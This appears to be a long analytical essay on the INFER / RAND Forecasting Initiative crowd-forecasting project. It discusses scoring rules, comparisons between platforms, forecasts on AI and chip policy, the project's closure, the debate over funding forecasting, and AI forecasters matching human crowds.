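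The scoring rule can change which crowd ranks higher. Suppose one crowd gives each of ten events a 99% chance, another gives each a 70% chance, and nine of the events happen. The first crowd has the better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.130. Under Metaculus's logarithmic baseline score, where higher is better, the second crowd ranks higher, averaging 36 points against 32, because the first crowd loses 564 points on the event that didn't happen. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Brier score throughout, but one can't compare the scores that different sites publish without checking which rule each site used.

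### INFER on the invasion of Ukraine

The invasion of Ukraine gave outsiders a rare chance to see several platforms forecast nearly the same event. The forecaster Clay Graubard plotted their probabilities in the weeks beforehand. Scott Alexander discussed the graph in *Ukraine Warcasting*, a March 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander called INFER "totally unreactive", with a forecast that drifted upwards regardless of the news. Good Judgment's superforecasters reacted most. Manifold did worse than any platform on the graph. It stood at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion began on 24 February. Alexander thought Metaculus compared well with Good Judgment, but couldn't tell how much of this came from the wording of the questions. The questions also had different end dates, and a forecast that Russia would invade by the end of the year should be higher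 than one for the end of the month.

Alexander didn't know why INFER's line was so flat, or whether reacting to news was necessarily good. One possible cause is how INFER combined forecasts. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crowd forecast was at first the plain mean of all individual forecasts, with a plan to later give more weight to people with good records. A mean moves slowly when most people don't update their forecasts. If 100 people have answered 30% and 25 of them return and raise their forecasts to 90%, the mean only reaches 45%. Good Judgment Open's rule, the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts, would give 90%.

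If that is what happened, INFER's active forecasters may have followed the news as closely as those on any other platform, but an official reading the crowd forecast would still have been warned late. This was one event, though, and INFER had been running under its new name and host for less than four weeks.

### ForecastBench

RFI's questions also went into ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems and people forecast future events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) listed 2,060 questions from platforms in the benchmark's question bank: 915 from Polymarket, 722 from Metaculus, 405 from Manifold and 18 from RFI. Another 4,375 came from five datasets on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices.

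RFI supplied under 1% of the platform questions, but each had a far better chance of selection than a Polymarket question because ForecastBench aimed to draw the same number from each of its nine sources. A round had 500 single questions and 500 pairs made from them, so an equal share of the single questions would have been about 56 per source. The benchmark could have used all 18 of RFI's questions, but only about one in sixteen of Polymarket's.

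The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still includes RFI among the four platforms in September 2025, when each round had 250 platform questions. The project's site is now a read-only archive, so it can't supply new questions or crowd forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench data up to August 2026, still lists "Infer" as a source. Any Infer questions that still count towards the scores presumably date from before the closure.

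ForecastBench can't rank the platforms because its correction for question difficulty gives every platform's crowd a score of zero, including RFI's and Metaculus's. For each platform question, it subtracts the Brier score of that platform's crowd forecast from the forecaster's Brier score. This is a sensible way to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

The benchmark's data allow a comparison between superforecasters and the platforms' combined crowds. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions from the bank, and 57 of the platform questions have since resolved. Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.083 for the superforecasters' median and 0.100 for the crowd forecasts on the day the answers were due. The superforecasters had seen the crowd forecasts from ten days earlier, so their forecasts were not independent of the crowds'.

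The 95% interval for their lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, or about 0.017 either side of the estimate. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If questions in another test varied as much, two platforms would need to share about 57 × (0.017/0.010)², or roughly 165, questions before a difference of 0.01 exceeded the margin. RFI's archive has 409 questions, and only some will have close equivalents on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open.

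Dominus also found that, on 3,175 resolved questions, the crowds' Brier score was 0.084 ten days before the due date and 0.077 on the due date.

Changes in the pool of questions can move a score even when the forecasts stay the same. ForecastBench publishes an index, on which higher scores are better, calculated as 100 × (1 − √(d + C)), where d is a forecaster's Brier score minus the crowds' and C is the crowds' average Brier score over the whole pool. Between April and August 2026, C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters made no new forecasts and their d stayed at −0.017, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6.

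### A million forecasts, without INFER

The largest study of forecasting platforms so far appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts in twelve subject areas over a decade, according to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (2026). The forecasts came from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The study did not include INFER or Good Judgment.

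The team tested calibration, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and found that the platforms were very well calibrated overall. The economist Tabarrok (2026) praised this result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

A calibrated forecast may contain very little information. If 30% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster who gives a quarter of the events a 90% chance and the rest 10%, and is right about those odds, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09. Two platforms can therefore both be perfectly calibrated while one is much more useful than the other.

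The errors the team found are more relevant to the project. Blizovsky reports that the platforms' probabilities were too low on elections but too high on military conflict, international relations and technology, which were the project's main subjects. Nobody has shown that its crowd had the same bias, although Foretell's probabilities were also too high on the two facial recognition questions it missed.

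The team became more cautious before publication. In the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, they suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". They dropped this from the published abstract, which mentions errors in "highly consequential areas".

Hypermind, which runs its own prediction markets, also used calibration in a comparison published in July 2026. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reported an average calibration error under one percentage point across 1,141 Hypermind markets since 2014. Many of Hypermind's questions could not have had a counterpart on Polymarket or Kalshi, because neither existed for the first half of that period.

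### Superforecasters against Polymarket

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, published by Good Judgment, compares the company's superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. It scores the probabilities that each gave to a rise, a cut and no change on every day for which both had forecasts.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
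|---|---|---|
| Average over 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Average over 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of days. The first row gives more weight to meetings that were open for forecasting longer, while the second weights all meetings equally. Switching between the two averages changes Polymarket's score by 0.033, which is more than the 0.024 gap between it and the superforecasters. If the two sides had each published their own average using different methods, the result could have been reversed.

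Because the questions and dates match, this comparison is better evidence about two platforms than anything in Halawi and colleagues' table. It is still a small test. A forecaster who misjudges a rate decision is usually wrong for weeks, so the 1,756 days provide little more independent evidence than the 25 meetings. Karvetski gave no margin of error. He also works for Good Judgment, which chose the subject and had already advertised that it beat the futures markets on it.

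## 2024 to 2026: forecasting for AI governance and the end of the project

Few events in AI governance are like interest rate decisions, which suit forecasting contests because central banks announce a number on known dates. The project therefore used decomposition to turn officials' concerns into forecast questions.

### What the project asked about AI

The project treated AI mainly as a contest between countries. The RAND Forecasting Initiative said its AI topic was about which countries would lead in research, microelectronics and software, and which would train and keep the people they needed. The description didn't mention accidents, misuse or loss of control.

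In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether, within a year, a Chinese organisation would have a language model in the top three of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Eighty-eight people answered, and the crowd forecast was still only 30% when DeepSeek-R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025. One such miss proves little, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. But the forecast wouldn't have given officials early warning that Chinese developers were catching up.

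The crowd also missed a question about talent. In 2022, 55 people forecast where the United States would rank in AI skills, as measured by LinkedIn profiles. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive, they gave third place a 57% chance, but the United States ranked fourth or lower, which they had given a 21% chance.

The project's forecasts about chips were more accurate. Foretell's crowd gave a 64% chance that none of five Chinese chipmakers would come under new US export controls in 2021, and none did, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In 2022, INFER's crowd gave a 3% chance that China's leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, would list a new model on its website, and the company didn't list one.

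The crowd's forecasts on two policy questions from 2025 look like clear successes, since it gave both events a low probability and neither happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded a final forecast of 5% for new US export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The crowd's forecast for a federal law regulating AI was 1%.

Late forecasts are easier, though. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's figures from December 2025, the chance of new export controls was 10%, down 45 percentage points since 9 May. The crowd forecast in May was about 55%, which gives a Brier score of 0.30, worse than always answering 50%. The final forecast of 5% gives 0.0025. Anyone planning for export controls in the spring would have had only the 55% forecast.

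The wording of that question also limited its use. Only controls that applied broadly counted, so a new restriction aimed at China alone would have left the answer at "no". Even an accurate forecast could therefore have given an official very little information about US policy on selling chips to China.

### Who used the forecasts

INFER's staff gave government analysts reports on warning signs of disruption to semiconductor supply chains. They also put questions about AI and misinformation to both INFER's crowd and attendees of the Phoenix Challenge, a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. INFER reported "striking differences" between the two groups on the immediate risks of AI, and attendees then discussed these differences at the seminar.

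In 2024 an unnamed part of the US government asked for forecasts on several security subjects, including China's AI technology. The RAND Forecasting Initiative described the forecasts as part of a wider effort to make decision-makers aware of unlikely events with serious consequences.

RAND's work on lithography is the best-documented case. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow there, wanted to know whether China could build the machines that US export controls were keeping from it. She helped write two forecasting questions. The first was whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would make a deep ultraviolet machine that could process at least 140 silicon wafers an hour. The second was about extreme ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns, at 90 wafers an hour before 2030. Dang told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that her team would compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's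 own analysts and use the results when proposing policies to keep the US ahead in AI.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, consider each other's reasons and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate. But only the first of the two deadlines had passed when RAND published the study in May 2026. With only one outcome to score, a group can do better simply because it was more pessimistic, if the machine doesn't appear, or more optimistic if it does.

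Even some of RAND's keenest forecasters had found limited use for the crowd's forecasts. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in an internal tournament, said he hadn't yet used the project's forecasts directly in research, but he had used similar methods and thought breaking questions into parts improved research design. His colleague Chris Adams saw little practical value in questions about very unlikely events. He would rather forecast a quantity, such as the number of drones registered in the US, than whether there would be a drone strike.

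These accounts show that people in and around government asked for and received forecasts, but none describes a decision that the forecasts changed.

### What Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute asked

Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Philip Tetlock co-founded, have both asked about the risks and abilities of advanced AI as well as about policy.

| | The project | Metaculus | Forecasting Research Institute |
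|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI question | Will a country gain ground, or a government act? | When will AI reach a given ability, and what will follow? | How large is a risk, and how much would a safeguard reduce it? |
| Who answers | Volunteers, paid Pros and RAND staff | Anyone, with paid Pros on some questions | Invited experts and superforecasters |
| Usual horizon | Months to a year or so | Months to decades | Several years or more |
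| Intended reader | US officials and RAND researchers | The public, officials and researchers | Governments, AI companies and grant-makers |

Some of Metaculus's policy questions would have fitted easily on INFER. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) concerned the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The final crowd forecast was 99%, and the answer was yes. Metaculus forecasters also gave an 89% chance that a US president would revoke or substantially change the 2023 executive order on AI safety, as happened on 20 January 2025.

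Other questions would have been out of place on a site for defence officials. About 1,900 people had forecast the date of artificial general intelligence on Metaculus when the estimate stood at November 2032. The Metaculus crowd also gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the human population by 95% or more. Nobody can check a forecast like that in time to learn from it, and there may be nobody able to check it after a catastrophe of that size.

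Questions about what AI systems can do fall between these extremes. Metaculus and a Harvard student group ran a series of them called *How capable will top AI models be in 2025?* It covered scores on standard tests and whether AI agents could copy themselves and adapt without human help. A developer or regulator could use these forecasts to decide when new safeguards should be ready. The series drew on work by Eli Lifland, who had been on Foretell's winning team.

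The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its forecasters rather than relying on whoever signs up. In November 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts about AI. Some questions will resolve while the panel is still running, so researchers can see which experts deserve more trust on the questions that remain. Officials are also more used to citing named specialists than an anonymous crowd, even an accurate one.

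From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested its own alternative to INFER's decomposition, called "conditional trees", in which experts look for earlier events that would change their estimate of a distant risk. For example, an expert might give an AI disaster a 10% chance and a certain warning sign a 25% chance. They would raise their estimate of the disaster to 25% if the sign appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't, which is consistent with the original estimate because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. A question about the warning sign is valuable because either answer would change the estimate, whereas a question that would leave it at 10% either way is worthless for this purpose, even if it is easy to settle.

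INFER's workshops also looked for events relevant to a larger issue. With a conditional tree, however, experts must state in advance how much each event would matter, whereas Foretell's analysts had to judge this themselves when they weighted their metrics.

### Two proposals for government use

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a new crowd forecasting programme in a memo to the administration that took office in January 2025. Under its plan, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, would have hired an experienced research centre to run a pilot. The memo named two candidates, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE.

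Decision-makers from bodies such as the National Security Council and the Defense Department would help write the questions. Forecasts would go into regular intelligence briefings, and a later review would examine how they had influenced decisions. That review would have provided evidence of influence, which the project's own accounts lack.

The memo acknowledged that earlier attempts had "fallen flat due in large part to internal politics". Its main answer was to present forecasting as a complement to ordinary analysis, so that analysts wouldn't see it as a rival. That might have reduced their resistance, but it wouldn't have given a senior official a reason to act on an unwelcome probability.

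RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) similarly argued for building forecasts into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, where analysts argue from an adversary's point of view. A probability could show which of several scenarios was becoming more likely, much as Foretell's forecasts were meant to in 2020. This approach requires less of an agency than a separate forecasting site does, but it also makes the forecasts' contribution harder to measure, because they become part of a longer assessment.

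### The closure

By August 2026 the project's website was a read-only archive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative announced there that it had "concluded", without giving a date or a reason.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative doesn't seem to have planned the project's end far ahead. In November 2025 it opened a question about export controls on the most advanced AI models that was due to close on 1 August 2026, and the site was still live in March 2026.

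Lost funding is one possible explanation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had closed its separate forecasting fund by 30 March 2026, though it still made some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. But Open Philanthropy's known grant was a two-year grant to INFER, and the public record doesn't show who funded the project at RAND, so the close dates only suggest a connection.

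The archive has results for 298 of the 409 questions. Some of the other 111 were never meant to be scored, including the two on lithography. For the scored questions, visitors can see how the crowd forecast moved but not the individual forecasts behind it. Researchers therefore can't use the public archive to test whether combining those forecasts better would have made INFER's crowd forecast change faster before the invasion of Ukraine.

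### The dispute over funding

The project's results are also relevant to a wider debate about whether donors should fund forecasting. Much of the charitable funding for forecasting has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good.

INFER had been criticised before. When Open Philanthropy set up its forecasting programme, one experienced forecaster wrote that the public impact of INFER and Metaculus had been underwhelming for the money. He allowed that they might have had some private influence on decision-makers but doubted that it was enough. Another critic wanted to know who read INFER's reports and whether its staff had regular contact with senior officials, which the people making the forecasts had no way of knowing.

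In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold criticized forecasting more broadly. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it and argued that this should have produced visible results by now. He knew of no important decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved, whereas animal welfare groups could point to hens out of cages and malaria charities to lives saved. He thought forecasting kept its funding partly because effective altruists enjoyed it, and that it made them feel more useful than they were.

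The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and that it had also advised senior US national security officials. He couldn't give details of most of this because it was confidential.

He did give one example that outsiders can partly check. In an earlier tournament on threats to humanity's survival, forecasters had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. They had also found that progress on those tests wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's effects. The chief executive said this was part of the reason Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests, and its public announcement cited the tournament. The forecasts did contribute to a decision, but the decision-maker was a grant-maker already committed to forecasting,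 which is easier to persuade than a sceptical government department.

His other public evidence was mostly citations by newspapers, well-known researchers, and policy reports such as the International AI Safety Report. Citations show that people noticed the work, but not that anybody acted on it or that acting on it was wise. One critic suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI could even have made companies' safety policies worse.

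The chief executive compared the institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that either is worth the money. He conceded that forecasting's impact was still far from what he had hoped, and that he didn't know whether it would become large enough.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, which had built the project's website, blamed customers' internal politics. He said his companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks, and that those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. Acting on a forecast, he said, could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control. He also defended the cost of trying to influence the US government, where even getting a meeting may require introductions from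 former senior officials, and contracts can then take months.

This is one supplier's account of its own lost customers, but it matches what national security professionals said about why the classified market went unused. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts were good. An organisation that ignores its forecasts has little reason to notice when they are wrong, so it would be unlikely to cancel over accuracy even if the forecasts were poor.

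The founder and the Manifold forecaster both thought that forecasts had rarely changed decisions and that funders had spent too much on platforms. The Manifold forecaster wanted to stop most of the funding, while the founder wanted to move it to getting leaders to use forecasts, for example by having them agree beforehand what they would do if a probability passed a certain level.

About the project itself, the critics have the stronger public argument. Its forecasts were intended for officials from the start of INFER, but after more than four years its published record contains requests, reports and meetings, and no example of a decision that the forecasts changed. Intelligence agencies would probably keep such an example secret, so its absence doesn't prove that the project failed. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant could reasonably have asked to see an example in private.

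### AI forecasters

AI was catching up with human crowds at forecasting. Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 participants. Its forecasts were still significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd and not significantly better than always answering 50%.

Metaculus has since compared teams of its best bots with teams of its human Pros. The Pros led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported parity between AI and human forecasters in July 2026.

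If these are points on Metaculus's peer score, one side's lead over the other is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the leading and trailing sides gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 would then mean that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did, such as 61% where the bots gave 50%. A lead of 0.26 would be the difference between 50.13% and 50%.

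Forecasters on Metaculus hadn't expected a tie so soon. On a question about when an AI would forecast better than humans on the site, their estimate was August 2032 before Metaculus annulled it. The tie came six years before that date, although the question wasn't about a tie.

Equal accuracy matters because AI forecasts are much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. An analyst could ask an AI the exact question an official cares about and include confidential documents, which no public crowd could see. AI could also answer thousands of conditional questions, which people soon tire of, such as how likely a cyberattack would be with and without a certain safeguard.

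Human crowds could still improve on AI forecasts when the two make different mistakes. That benefit would shrink if AI systems read human forecasts online and came to make the same mistakes. Paying 50 Pros every month would make sense only on questions where that improvement was worth the cost.

Neither kind of forecaster has yet earned much trust on questions about AI. The institute's chief executive said that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. INFER's successor erred in the same direction when it gave a 30% chance of a Chinese model being in the top three. An AI forecaster that only matches people on such questions could repeat their mistake, and its accuracy on elections and conflicts wouldn't reveal it.

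People may also learn from making forecasts themselves. Adams said that RAND's training had given structure to what its analysts already did, and Matveyenko learned to start from how often similar events had happened. An analyst who only receives a probability from a machine misses that practice. This is a better argument for having officials and analysts forecast than for recruiting thousands of strangers to do it.

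Cheaper forecasts don't remove the obstacle that Cultivate Labs' founder described. A minister who ignores 3,000 people can ignore a machine just as easily.
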